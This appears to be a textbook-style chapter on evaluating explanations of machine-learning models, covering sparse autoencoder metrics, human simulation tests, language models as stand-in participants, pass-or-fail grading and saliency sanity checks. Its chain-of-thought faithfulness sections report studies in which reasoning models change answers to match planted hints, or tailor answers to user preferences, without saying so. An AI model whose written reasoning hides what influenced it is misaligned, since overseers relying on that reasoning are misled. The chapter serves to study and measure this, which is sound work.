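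To check these metrics against a known answer, Chanin trained 35 SAEs on artificial activations built from 16,384 known features, and added a perfect SAE that used the correct features. SCR ranked the perfect SAE below 11 of the 35 trained ones. At its standard setting, TPP had almost no correlation (−0.03) with how closely an SAE's features matched the true ones. On Gemma, with 500 features switched off, both scores fell as training went on, so by that measure an untrained SAE would be better than a trained one.

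SCR and TPP are two of the five metrics on which Matryoshka did best, so the SAEBench evidence is weaker than it first appeared. The RAVEL result is more dependable because its overall score barely changed when Chanin repeated the test on the same SAE, though he could not check it against known features. He did not audit the absorption metric. The case against relying on sparsity and fidelity alone still holds because it is also supported by the extreme example of one active feature at a time. Chanin also cites work by Korznikov and colleagues in which SAEs with random features matched trained ones on automated interpretability, concept detection and causal editing.

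None of the metrics separated SAEs as clearly as reconstruction error. Reconstruction error is therefore convenient for tracking progress, but it does not measure whether people can understand the features. Karvonen and colleagues recommend training each new type of SAE at several sparsity levels, with L0 between 20 and 200, so that nobody mistakes a difference in sparsity for an improvement in design. Chanin's results suggest also repeating the training from different random starting points. When he compared four similar SAEs from three starting points each, a different SAE scored best each time on several metrics.

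## Testing explanations on people with simplified tasks

Human-grounded evaluation directly tests how well people cope with an explanation, which its size indicates only indirectly. Four simplified tasks are common, and they measure different things, so a method can do well on one and badly on another.

### The four tasks

In a forced choice, a volunteer sees two explanations and picks the better one. For Applicant 1, the options might be "approved because income is high and the record is clean" and "approved because employment is stable". Many people might choose the second, which is plausible but unfaithful. The task measures plausibility, so it is suited to comparing the wording or layout of explanations that the evaluator already knows are faithful.

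In forward simulation, the volunteer predicts the model's output. Doshi-Velez and Kim specify that the right answer is whatever the model does, even when the model is wrong. A volunteer who has read the loan model's refusal rules should predict that it will refuse a low-income applicant with a clean record and a guarantor, whether or not the applicant would have repaid the loan.

In Doshi-Velez and Kim's version of counterfactual simulation, a volunteer sees an input, the model's output and an explanation, and says what would have to change for the model to give a different output. For Applicant 2, who has a clean record and a guarantor, a correct answer would be a low income, or the loss of both the clean record and the guarantor.

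Open answers like these take time to collect and mark. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) therefore changed the inputs for the participants and asked them to predict the new output. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) defines the task the same way. A question such as "Would the model still approve Applicant 2 with a poor record?" has a yes-or-no answer (here, yes), which is easy to mark but also easy to guess.

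An intruder-spotting task tests whether people see the things a model groups together as belonging together. For the "clean record or guarantor" unit in the neural version of the loan model, an evaluator could show people five applicants, four who activate the unit and one who does not, and ask which one does not belong. If most people pick correctly, the unit has a meaning they can recognise.

### The original intruder test

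*Reading Tea Leaves* (Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2009) introduced the intruder test for topic models. These models find groups of words, called topics, in a collection of documents and describe each document as a mixture of topics. Researchers had usually judged the models by how well they predicted the words in unseen documents, and assumed that the topics meant something to people.

To test a topic, Chang and colleagues took its five most probable words and added a word that was improbable in that topic but common in another, so that people could not pick it out just because it was rare. They shuffled the six words and asked people which one did not belong. Most people can pick out "apple" from "dog, cat, horse, apple, pig, cow". If the topic's own words have nothing in common, people have to guess, and will be right about one time in six.

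Eight people answered each question. One topic from the *New York Times* contained the words "committee", "legislation", "proposal", "republican" and "taxis". Seven of the eight chose "taxis" as the intruder, although the model had included it in the topic, so the topic scored very low.

A second task tested whether topics suited their documents. People read a document's title and opening sentences and chose among four topics, three that the model had assigned to the document and one that it had not.

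The team compared three types of topic model on newspaper and Wikipedia articles. The correlated topic model, which learns which topics tend to occur together, usually predicted unseen documents best, but people generally did worst with its topics. Predictive performance was therefore a poor guide to whether the topics made sense. The test itself may explain part of the gap, because Chang and colleagues note that the intruder could come from a closely related topic, which would make it harder to spot in this type of model.

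### Designing a simulation test

Suppose a bank wants to know whether rules or feature attributions better help people predict its loan model's decisions. Volunteers' prior knowledge is a problem, because someone who assumes that lenders approve all applicants with a high income and no others would be right about 14 of the 16 possible applicants without seeing an explanation.

The bank can avoid this by disguising the model as a machine that sorts stones. Red replaces high income, smooth a clean record, striped a guarantor, and heavy the postcode. The machine accepts red stones that are smooth or striped. The logic is the same, but nobody has expectations about which stones it should accept. The disguise also lets the bank recruit almost anyone, though it would need loan officers to find out how people with expert knowledge use the explanations.

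The choice of test stones also matters, because the machine rejects ten of the sixteen and a volunteer who always answers "reject" would be right 62.5% of the time. A better test set has four accepted stones and four rejected ones, including the two red stones that are neither smooth nor striped. The other eight stones are for practice, and all fit the simpler rule "accept red stones". Anyone who learns only that rule will get six of the eight test stones right, or 75%, while someone who has understood a good explanation can get all eight.

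The bank assigns volunteers at random to three groups. During practice, one group sees rules, one sees attributions and one sees only the stones and the machine's decisions. Without that last group, the bank could not tell how much people learned from the explanations and how much from the examples. Volunteers predict the machine's decision on each practice stone and then see the correct answer. A short quiz, with a pass mark chosen in advance, checks that they understand the instructions. The feedback stops when the scored questions begin, so that people can't learn the rule from the test.

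The volunteers must not see the machine's decisions on the test stones, or explanations of those decisions. An explanation such as "Accepted because it is red and smooth" states the decision outright. Shapley values also reveal it, though less obviously. They add up to 5/8 for every accepted stone and −3/8 for every rejected one, so a volunteer could answer every question correctly by checking whether the total was positive.

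The bank should also fix the number of volunteers beforehand, so that it cannot stop as soon as the results look good. A standard approximation for comparing two groups is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (σ / d)²

where n is the number of people in each group, σ is the standard deviation of their scores and d is the smallest difference worth detecting. The two constants give an 80% chance of finding a real difference of that size at the usual 5% significance level. To detect a difference of 10 percentage points when scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, the bank needs about 63 people per group. If the standard deviation is 30, it needs about 141. Asking each person more questions makes individual scores less noisy, but it doesn't make up for having too few people, since people differ in ability.

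Reports often leave out details like these. *On the Design and Evaluation of Human-centered Explainable AI Systems* (Mangold, Zietz and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 65 user studies and found a lack of validation, standardisation and documentation.

### Early experiments with text, tables and pictures

Hase and Bansal designed their experiment to fix weaknesses in earlier ones. In three of those, people predicted outputs for the same examples that came with explanations. None had compared the same examples with and without explanations.

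The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. One model classified extracts from film reviews as positive or negative, and another used personal records to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. In the forward test, students studied 16 examples with the model's predictions, then predicted its output for new cases. They then studied the same examples with explanations and predicted the new cases again. In the counterfactual test, they predicted the model's output for an altered input, first without an explanation of its original prediction and then with one.

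Half of the model predictions in the test were correct and half were incorrect, so students could not succeed by always giving the true answer. Some students took a second test with another method and dataset, which brought the total to 39 tests and 2,166 responses. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after students saw explanations. The last two columns regroup the same responses by type of test.

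| Method | What students saw | Reviews | Personal records | Forward | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Weights for five features | 1.0 | **11.3** | 5.7 | 5.3 |
| Anchors | Conditions that make the prediction very likely | 1.7 | 5.0 | 0.9 | 5.7 |
| Prototype | A similar known case and the features that matter | 3.7 | 1.7 | −2.6 | **9.5** |
| Decision boundary | Edits that lead to a different prediction | −1.9 | 5.3 | −0.9 | 2.5 |
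| Composite | A combination of all four | 3.8 | 0.3 | −2.1 | 7.4 |

Average accuracy without explanations ranged from 63% to 71%. Only the two results in bold were statistically significant. They are modest evidence for LIME and the prototypes, because even if no method worked, we would expect one of the twenty comparisons to be significant at the 5% level by chance. The other results are not good evidence that the remaining methods are useless, because most estimates had a margin of error of around 10 points.

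Hase and Bansal attribute any improvement to the explanations, but the students also studied the examples twice and answered the same questions twice. A group that repeated both rounds without explanations would show how much of the improvement came from practice.

A reasonable explanation may not help people predict what a model will do with a changed input. In one case, the model rated a review of a "bittersweet" film as positive, and the Anchors explanation gave the presence of that word as the condition for the prediction. The altered review replaced "bittersweet" with "teary" and made two other changes. Because the explanation only covered reviews containing "bittersweet", it gave students no basis for predicting the model's rating without it. Across all the methods, only 7 of 13 answers about the altered review were correct.

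The students also rated how well each explanation showed the reasons for a prediction. The researchers found no evidence that people who rated an explanation more highly predicted the model's behavior better. Composite explanations had some of the highest ratings but no clear effect on the students' accuracy.

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) ran 19 studies of visual explanations with 50 people each. They tested four methods, including Grad-CAM heatmaps and ProtoPNet, a model that matches parts of a picture to similar patches from its training pictures. In most of the studies, they used bird species that few non-experts can tell apart and hid the species names, so that people had to rely on the explanations.

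In one task, participants saw a single prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. With Grad-CAM, they accepted 72% of the correct bird predictions but also 67% of the incorrect ones. With the other three methods, they accepted 54% to 63% of the incorrect ones. Kim and colleagues conclude that explanations make people trust wrong predictions. That may be true, but the task had no group without explanations, and people might have accepted most predictions anyway.

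It is harder to pass the main task on trust alone. Participants saw four possible species for one picture, each with its own explanation, and had to choose the correct one, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time. When the model's own prediction was correct, participants chose correctly 71% of the time with Grad-CAM, 55% with ProtoPNet and 34% with ProtoTree, which sorts pictures with a decision tree. People in pilot studies found the full tree of 511 decision points overwhelming, so the ProtoTree result comes from a simplified version in which participants made only the last two decisions.

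Individual scores varied widely, often with a standard deviation of around 30 points. With 50 people per group, a comparison between two methods would reliably detect only differences of about 17 points or more.

### Explanations that carry no information

People may like an explanation simply because they were given one. To test this, researchers use placebic explanations, which sound like reasons but add no information. For Applicant 1, a placebic explanation might be "the model considered your income, record, guarantor and address, and found that you qualify".

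Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, compared such explanations with actionable ones, which contain information people can use. Their 189 American participants chose the age at which each of several imaginary people should start claiming Social Security, the US state pension, to receive the most money. An online calculator supplied the correct answers. Participants practised on ten scenarios, then answered ten new ones without explanations.

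During practice, all three groups of 63 saw the correct ages. One group saw only the ages. Another also saw placebic explanations, for example that claiming at 70 brings this person the most money in the long run. The third also saw actionable explanations, for example that someone with a long lifespan should claim later to get larger monthly payments.

In the test, the average error was 2.52 years after actionable explanations, 3.05 after placebic ones and 2.87 after none. The difference between actionable and placebic explanations was significant (p = 0.0025). The more important difference, between actionable explanations and none, was not quite significant (p = 0.073). The actionable group earned significantly larger bonuses than the group without explanations, but the bonus was the same for all errors of four years or more. The evidence that actionable explanations helped is therefore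 reasonable but not strong.

Participants' satisfaction ratings did not reflect the difference in quality between actionable and placebic explanations. Satisfaction with the AI assistant was the same in both groups, to within half a point on a seven-point scale. Satisfaction with the practice section did not differ significantly between the groups either, but participants with lower error in the test tended to be more satisfied with it (a correlation of −0.39 between satisfaction and error). People seem to have rated their own success more than the explanations.

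Shymanski and colleagues also expected placebic explanations to satisfy people more than no explanation, but found no significant difference. This goes against their earlier argument that almost any explanation raises satisfaction. They suggest that other features of the practice section may already have satisfied people.

The researchers wrote the actionable explanations by hand to match a calculator with known rules. The experiment is therefore good evidence about questionnaires but little evidence about whether an automatic explanation method can produce equally useful text. Even so, a fourth group with placebic explanations would improve the stone-sorting test.

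### What a correct prediction shows

If people predict a model's outputs better with an explanation than without one, the explanation has given them useful information about those outputs, but not necessarily the model's reasons for them. Suppose the bank applicants with clean records are exactly those with steady jobs. People could then make perfect predictions from an explanation that the model approves applicants with a high income and either a steady job or a guarantor, even though the model uses their records and has no input for jobs. A forward test with ordinary applicants would not expose this error, but a counterfactual question about an applicant with a clean record and no steady job could.

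Explanations can also help people predict a model's wrong answer without helping them recognise that it is wrong. In HIVE, participants used Grad-CAM explanations for pictures of birds that the model had misclassified. They identified the model's answer 54% of the time but the correct answer only 26% of the time, which is no better than guessing.

Only experiments on the decisions people make at work can establish whether explanations improve those decisions. A good score on a simplified task is not enough, because loan officers, for example, have other evidence and can overrule the model.

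A low score is also hard to interpret. Some students in Hase and Bansal's study had trouble remembering what they had learned by the time they had to use it, so even a faithful and clear explanation could fail. Letting people keep the explanation in front of them would show whether memory was the problem.

### Language models in place of volunteers

Experiments on people are cheaper than many researchers assume. One of the HIVE studies cost $70 for 50 participants. According to Kim and colleagues, the main demands are the time and expertise needed to design the study. Testing dozens of explanation methods on people is still rarely practical, so researchers have tried using software instead.

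*Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) trained small models to do forward simulation. After 16 training examples, the models were 94% accurate with LIME, 89% with Anchors and 82% without explanations. People in Hase and Bansal's experiment had scored in the same order, with 82%, 76% and 71%. But the models received an explanation of the item they had to predict, so some of their accuracy may have come from explanations that gave away the answer.

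*Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs* (Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues, 2024) repeated one user study with seven large language models in place of people and reproduced most of its conclusions. Later work has tested more carefully whether simulated participants behave like people, with mixed results.

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, gave the same kind of counterfactual test to 28 people and to language models, using explanations that models wrote of their own answers to yes-or-no questions. With explanations from GPT-4, a 2023 model, people's accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%, while their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. Among the language models that took the test, which were also given explanations from two other models, strong ones improved by about 15 percentage points on average and weak ones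 by about 30.

An evaluator who relied on the simulated participants would have greatly overestimated the benefit to people. Part of the gap may come from the instructions, because the language models first judged whether they could infer an answer, whereas people always had to guess. The simulated participants also matched people's individual answers only about 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

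Language models may also ignore the explanations. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) had them predict the outputs of text classifiers on test sets where half the classifiers' predictions were wrong. Language models that saw only the task and the class names still correctly predicted more than 70% of outputs on several datasets, and adding explanations changed few of their answers. They seem to have classified the texts themselves and often made the same mistakes as the classifier.

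Replacing the class names with labels such as "Class 0" was meant to prevent this, but Poché and colleagues showed that it creates another shortcut. They wrote an "explanation" that only linked Class 0 to the word "surgeon". It contained nothing about how the classifier worked, yet it scored higher than every concept-based method they tested. They recommend including an explanation like this as a comparison, using tasks that the language model cannot easily solve by itself, and choosing more test cases in which the classifier is wrong. Their simulated participants were fairly small models that did not reason step by step, so larger ones may behave differently.

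The most favourable evidence comes from Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, who adapted five published human studies for 14 language models that can also process images. They checked only whether the models put explanation types in the same order as people had, because the right order is enough to choose between methods. If μ₁ and μ₂ are people's average scores with two explanations, and ε₁ and ε₂ are the amounts by which a simulated participant's scores differ from them, the order is certain to survive when

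|ε₁ − ε₂| < |μ₁ − μ₂|

Suppose people score 64% with one explanation and 59% with another. If a language model scores 10 points higher than people with both, its scores rank the explanations in the same order. If it scores 10 points higher with the first and 16 points higher with the second, it gets 74% and 75%, which reverses the order.

The average rank correlation with the human results was 0.65, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship, and individual models ranged from 0.31 to 0.88. This is encouraging but less impressive than it looks. Three of the studies had only three conditions, so a random order would correlate positively half the time and match exactly one time in six. In a fourth study, on advice for people who had been refused loans, the researchers measured whether language models preferred advice that required smaller changes. People had shown only a moderate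 preference for such advice, so a higher correlation in that study does not necessarily mean a closer match to people.

Simulated participants agreed with people least reliably when people's own scores were close together or the explanations overlapped. For a study in which healthcare professionals improved a model's training data, two of the newer Claude models gave results that tended towards the reverse of the human order. This unreliability with close scores matters because new explanation methods often differ only slightly from existing ones. Kenny and colleagues recommend using simulated participants in addition to existing metrics, and suggest testing the most promising methods on people afterwards.

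Simulated participants can also help improve a test before volunteers take it. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) pilots questions on language models and examines the models' written reasoning to see whether simulated people from different demographic groups understand a question as intended. In the stone-sorting test, such a pilot might reveal that "smooth or striped" could be read as excluding stones that are both. The bank could then reword the rule before paying anyone to read it.

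## Scoring explanations as pass or fail

A volunteer's prediction in a simulation test is either right or wrong. Researchers often grade explanations with two values as well, such as pass and fail. They give these binary grades to whole types of model, single explanations and explanation methods.

### Calling a type of model interpretable

Many papers describe decision trees, rule lists and linear models as interpretable and neural networks as uninterpretable. Zachary Lipton objected to this in his 2016 essay *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*. He argued that "interpretable" covers several ideas, such as whether a person can work through the whole model and whether they can understand each of its parts. By either standard, a huge linear model or a very deep tree may be harder to understand than a compact neural network.

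The loan model's tree has three splits, while the tree that overwhelmed pilot participants in the HIVE experiments had 511. A label that applies to all decision trees doesn't reflect this difference.

Nauta and colleagues also reject the binary label. They list twelve properties of a good explanation, including correctness and compactness, and want evaluators to measure the degree to which an explanation has each one. The loan model's truth table, for example, is perfectly correct but not compact. "Interpretable" is harmless as shorthand for a model that people can try to read directly, but it doesn't indicate whether they will succeed.

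### Hits, misses and overlap thresholds

The pointing game is one of the simplest ways to grade a single heatmap as pass or fail. The evaluator finds the heatmap's highest-scoring point and records a hit if that point lies on the object named by the picture's label, and a miss otherwise. A method's score is its share of hits, so 80 hits in 100 pictures gives 80%.

The game scores only the heatmap's highest point, so a heatmap gets a hit if that point is on the horse, even if nearly all the rest of its score is on the grass. The share of hits also means little without a baseline. If the objects fill 40% of the average picture, a random point will hit 40% of the time, and always choosing the centre will often do better.

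Kim and colleagues use the name "pointing game" more broadly, for any test of how well a heatmap highlights the region people expect to matter. They note that these tests usually expect a single region, even though a model may combine several. A faithful heatmap for the classifier that recognised horses by a source tag would score a miss whenever it pointed to the tag. The pointing game therefore measures plausibility unless the evaluator has checked which parts of the picture the model uses.

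Another common way to grade a heatmap is to pass it if its overlap with the object exceeds 0.5, the threshold used in SMERF. Suppose the object and the highlighted area each cover 100 pixels. If they share 67, they cover 133 in total, so the overlap is 67/133, or 0.504, and the heatmap passes. With one fewer shared pixel, the overlap is 66/134, or 0.493, and the heatmap fails.

The threshold can also decide which method wins. Suppose method X has an overlap of 0.55 on all ten test pictures, while method Y has 0.9 on four and 0.45 on six:

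| Method | Mean overlap | Passes at 0.4 | Passes at 0.5 | Passes at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.55 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Y | 0.63 | 10 | 4 | 4 |

Y has the higher mean. The two methods tie at a threshold of 0.4, X wins at 0.5, and Y wins at 0.6, so anyone who chooses the threshold after seeing the results can make either method win. X is better for someone who needs a roughly correct region in every picture, and Y is better for someone who needs a few accurate outlines.

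### Whether a model mentions a hint

Reasoning models are language models trained to write out their reasoning, often called a chain of thought, before they answer. To test whether this reasoning is faithful, researchers add a hint to a question and check whether a model that changes its answer to match the hint mentions the hint in its reasoning.

Yanda Chen and colleagues ran this test on two models in 2025. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of the cases where one had changed its answer, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%.

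Young extended the test to 12 open-weight models, using 498 multiple-choice questions, with these steps:

1. Ask the model a question without a hint and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a particular wrong answer.
3. Keep the case only if the model changes its answer to the hinted one.
4. Have a judge read the model's reasoning and decide whether it acknowledges the hint as a reason for the answer.

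The main judge was another language model, Claude Sonnet 4. By its verdicts, the models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of 10,276 cases, with individual models ranging from 39.7% to 89.9%. The type of hint made a large difference:

| What the hint tells the model | Cases | Acknowledged |
|---|---|---|
| It gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
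| Tags attached to the question list this as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grading system expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer through unauthorised access | 3,232 | 79.4% |

DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged the hint in 74.8% of its cases, nearly twice the earlier figure. Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, that the judge used a broader definition of acknowledgment, and that the model may have changed. The higher rate is therefore not evidence that the model's reasoning has become more faithful.

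The rate also leaves out how often hints change a model's answers. Qwen3.5-27B and MiniMax-M2.5 have similar rates, 68.3% and 73.1%. But hints changed Qwen's answer 1,308 times and MiniMax's 554 times, so Qwen failed to acknowledge a hint about 415 times and MiniMax about 149 times. Someone relying on the written reasoning to reveal outside influences would be misled far more often by Qwen.

Some of the changed answers may have nothing to do with the hint. Young asked each question only once without a hint, and a model that is unsure may give different answers to slightly different prompts. If a model switches at random among the other three options, it will pick the hinted one about a third of the time. Its explanation would then be accurate without citing the hint, but the test would count it as a failure. Asking each question several times, with irrelevant changes to the wording, would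 show how often this happens.

The result also depends on which text the evaluator grades. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) searched for keywords in 10,506 cases where a hint had changed the answer. The hint appeared in both the reasoning and the final answer in 32.4% of cases, only in the reasoning in 55.4%, only in the answer in 0.5%, and in neither in 11.8%. The models would therefore score about 88% if graded on their reasoning and 33% if graded on their answers. Answers are usually much shorter than the reasoning, so an answer that omits the hint is weak evidence of concealment. But people who see only the answer would miss the hint in about two thirds of cases.

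### What counts as a mention

Different judges can reach different verdicts on the same text. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) compared three automated judges on the same 10,276 cases. A program that looked for set phrases passed 74.4%. A two-stage judge that used the same program and then sent the remaining cases to a panel of three language models passed 82.6%. Claude Sonnet 4 passed 69.7%. The 74.4% figure is inconsistent with the program's reported rates for the five hint types, which average about 82%, so the comparison between the other two judges is more dependable.

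Those two judges disagreed most about the professor hint. The two-stage judge passed 97.3% of these cases and Claude Sonnet 4 passed 53.9%. In 883 cases only the two-stage judge gave a pass, and in 2 cases only Claude did. A typical disputed response mentions the professor's suggestion, then says that careful analysis led to the same answer. The two-stage judge passes the response for mentioning the professor, while Claude fails it because it doesn't give the professor's view as a reason.

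Young considers both readings defensible. Claude's verdict is better for judging faithfulness. The model gave a different answer without the hint, so its claim to have reached the new answer independently is probably false. Mentioning the hint may be enough for someone who only wants a warning that it was present.

Two judges can have similar pass rates while disagreeing about many individual cases. In one comparison, on hints about the grading system, two judges gave opposite verdicts on 543 of 2,829 cases (19%), but their pass rates differed by only 2.9 percentage points because most of the disagreements cancelled out.

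Cohen's kappa measures agreement between judges beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For the professor hint, the two judges agreed on 56.5% of cases. One judge passed 97.3% of cases and the other passed 53.9%, so they would agree on about 53.7% by chance (0.973 × 0.539 + 0.027 × 0.461). Kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, is therefore only 0.06.

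The choice of judge also changed the ranking of models. Qwen3.5-27B came first of the 12 with the two-stage judge and seventh with Claude, while OLMo-3.1-32B rose from ninth to third.

Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) used a stricter test in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*. They gave 15 open-weight models information about a user's preferences, such as political views, and checked whether the reasoning stated a decision to tailor the answer to those preferences, rather than just mentioning them. The information came from the user's message or from a tool. It was either a plain summary or raw material, such as emails, from which the model had to infer the preference.

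All 15 models stated the decision less often when the information came from a tool than when it came from a user message, by 8 to 77 percentage points. They also all stated it less often when they had to infer the preference. Most earlier tests put every hint in the user's message, so they may overestimate how much a model discloses when it works with documents and tools.

Gema and colleagues also report how often models follow a preference without saying so:

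unstated adoption = share of answers that follow the preference × (1 − share of those that state the decision)

If half of all answers follow the preference and 60% of those state the decision, unstated adoption is 0.5 × 0.4, or 20%. Unlike a simple mention rate, this measure accounts for how often a model is influenced.

Some of these answers may match the preference by coincidence. Each question had two sides, and between 43% and 58% of the answers counted in each condition took the preferred one. The researchers planted each side equally often, so a model that ignored the preference and always took a side would match it about half the time. They reduced this problem by counting only questions on which the model had not taken a side without the planted information, but they may not have eliminated it.

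The researchers also had a second language model judge every response. It found more stated decisions than the first in all 15 models, but the two judges ranked the models similarly (correlation 0.85) and the main findings held. The differences between conditions are therefore more trustworthy than any single model's rate.

### Incomplete or false?

A hint test gives incomplete and false explanations the same grade, though a reasoning text that leaves out a hint may be incomplete without being false. For Applicant 1, "approved because income is high" is incomplete because it leaves out the clean record, while "approved because employment is stable" gives a reason the model never used.

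Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that researchers have overstated how unfaithful written reasoning is. In their main experiments on three small language models, at least 80% of responses failed the hint test. They then applied other tests to the failed responses. In one, a response passed if replacing its reasoning with three dots changed the answer. In another, they trained the model to forget one reasoning step at a time, and the response passed if forgetting any step changed the answer. For some models, more than half of the failed responses passed one of these tests.

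These results show that the written reasoning can affect the answer, but not that it reveals what influenced the answer. A hint can lead a model to write a biased argument that doesn't mention the hint, and that argument can then lead the model to the hinted answer. Zaman and Srivastava found evidence that unmentioned hints act partly through the reasoning.

They also sampled many responses to each question and estimated the chance that at least one of k responses mentions the hint. For a hint attributed to a professor, this chance reached almost 90% for one model at k = 16 but stayed below 50% for the other two. Sampling more responses raised the chance only slightly for hints given as metadata or visual marks.

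The 90% figure is less reassuring than it sounds. If each response has a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance that at least one of 16 responses mentions it is 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or 89%, but a user who reads only one response would still miss the hint 87% of the time. Still, Zaman and Srivastava are right that failing a hint test doesn't prove the stated reasons are false.

### Detection scoring

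Researchers can also give binary grades to text descriptions of the features inside a network. In detection scoring, an evaluator collects passages that activate a feature and passages that do not. The evaluator gives a judge, usually a language model, the description and the passages, but not the activations. The judge predicts which passages activate the feature, and the evaluator checks these predictions against the actual activations.

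The inactive passages largely determine how hard the test is. Suppose a feature responds only to pigs, but its description is "mammals". The judge correctly classifies all ten active passages as active. If the ten inactive passages are about tax law, it classifies those correctly too, and the description scores 100%. If six of them are about cows and dogs, the judge wrongly classifies those six as active, and the score falls to 14 out of 20, or 70%. To expose descriptions that are too broad, an evaluator therefore needs inactive passages on closely related subjects.

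Accuracy also depends on how many of the test passages activate the feature. If a feature is active in one passage in a thousand, a judge who always says no will be right 99.9% of the time on a random sample. Evaluators can avoid this by using equal numbers of active and inactive passages, or by reporting accuracy separately for each group. They also have to decide how strong an activation must be to count as active, since a yes-or-no answer treats very weak and very strong activations the same.

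The evaluator can instead present the passages in pairs, one active and one inactive, and have the judge pick the active one. Guessing is then right half the time. In 20 trials, the chance of guessing at least 14 correctly is 5.8%, and for at least 15 it is 2.1%, so the judge needs at least 15 correct answers to beat chance at the 5% level.

A description that scores below 15 out of 20 may still be useful. One that lets the judge choose correctly 70% of the time has only a 42% chance of passing with 20 trials, but about a 99% chance with 100 trials, where the pass mark is 59. However, if an evaluator tests 1,000 worthless descriptions with 20 trials each, about 21 will pass by luck.

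*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* found that a low score can also result from mistakes by the judge or from poor reference labels. Even a perfect score shows only that the description predicts when the feature is active. To learn how the feature affects the model's output, researchers have to change its activation and observe the effect.

### Correcting for a judge's mistakes

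An evaluator who knows how often a judge makes each kind of mistake can correct the overall pass rate with simple arithmetic. Suppose a judge passes 90% of correct explanations and 20% of wrong ones. If half of the explanations are correct, the judge's pass rate will be 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 55%.

In general, let s be the share of correct explanations that the judge passes, f the share of wrong ones that it passes, and r the reported pass rate. The true share of correct explanations is

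(r − f) / (s − f)

Here the formula gives (0.55 − 0.20) / (0.90 − 0.20) = 0.35 / 0.70, or 50%. Epidemiologists use it to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect diagnostic test.

To estimate s and f, the evaluator needs a sample of explanations whose correctness is known from planted answers or careful human labels. Small errors in these estimates can change the corrected figure substantially. If the judge actually passes 30% of wrong explanations, the corrected figure is 0.25 / 0.60, or 42%. Checking 100 wrong explanations would leave a margin of error of about 8 percentage points around an estimate of 20%.

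The correction also increases random error. With 100 explanations, a reported rate of 55% has a margin of error of about 10 points, and dividing by 0.70 raises it to about 14. If a judge barely distinguishes right from wrong, the correction is useless. In HIVE, people who saw Grad-CAM heatmaps accepted correct predictions only 5 percentage points more often than incorrect ones. Correcting for a judge like that would mean dividing by 0.05, which multiplies every error by 20.

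An overall agreement rate isn't enough to correct a reported pass rate for the judge's errors. Zaman and Srivastava's judge agreed with their own labels 80% of the time. A judge with that agreement rate mislabels 20 of every 100 explanations. If it wrongly passes all 20, the reported pass rate is 20 points too high, but if it wrongly passes ten and wrongly fails ten, the errors cancel out and the reported rate is correct.

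Judges may also make different mistakes with different explanation methods, especially if one method's errors are more convincing. Suppose 60% of method P's explanations and 70% of method Q's are correct, and the judge passes 90% of the correct ones from each. If the judge also passes 40% of P's wrong explanations but only 10% of Q's, the overall pass rates will be 70% for P and 66% for Q, so P will appear better even though fewer of its explanations are correct. An evaluator comparing methods should therefore estimate the judge's error rates separately for each one.

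Human labels are not perfect either. Young cites work by Gordon and colleagues on programs that detect toxic comments. Accounting for disagreement among human labellers reduced the programs' measured performance from 0.95 to 0.73, where guessing would score 0.5. At least two people should label the sample independently, and the evaluator should publish how often they agreed.

### Tests that a method has to pass

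Pass-or-fail grades can also rule out entire explanation methods. The best-known example is the randomisation check from *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, by Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues. The check replaces a model's learned weights with random ones, and a method fails if its heatmaps stay the same.

For the model f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, a gradient explanation is (w₁, w₂), so changing the weights changes the explanation and the method passes. An edge detector doesn't use the weights, so its output stays the same when they change, and it fails.

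The paper's second test trains a network on pictures with shuffled labels. The network can memorise these labels but cannot learn any real connection between pictures and labels, so its heatmaps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests, while Guided BackProp and Guided Grad-CAM failed.

Integrated Gradients had no clear result. After randomisation, its heatmaps still looked similar to the originals and ranked the pixels similarly when the researchers ignored the signs of the scores. When they included the signs, the correlation with the original scores fell to about zero almost immediately. For example, the scores (4, −3, 1) and (−4, 3, −1) are opposites, but they become identical if the signs are ignored.

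Adebayo and colleagues conclude that methods that fail are unsuitable for tasks that depend on the model, such as finding its faults. They regard passing as a minimum requirement, and *Trustworthy Machine Learning* calls it a necessary condition. Passing is never sufficient, because a program could pass easily by using the network's weights only to seed a random number generator. It would produce a different heatmap for every set of weights without explaining anything.

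Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that a method can also fail because of the pictures chosen for the test. If a picture shows only a handwritten digit on an empty background, heatmaps for a trained and an untrained network may both highlight the digit, even if the method responds to the model's weights.

They therefore designed tasks in which the trained network has to ignore part of the picture. In one, each image combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one determined the label. Guided BackProp highlighted both photographs for the untrained network but only the relevant one for the trained network. Guided BackProp and plain gradients both passed these tasks.

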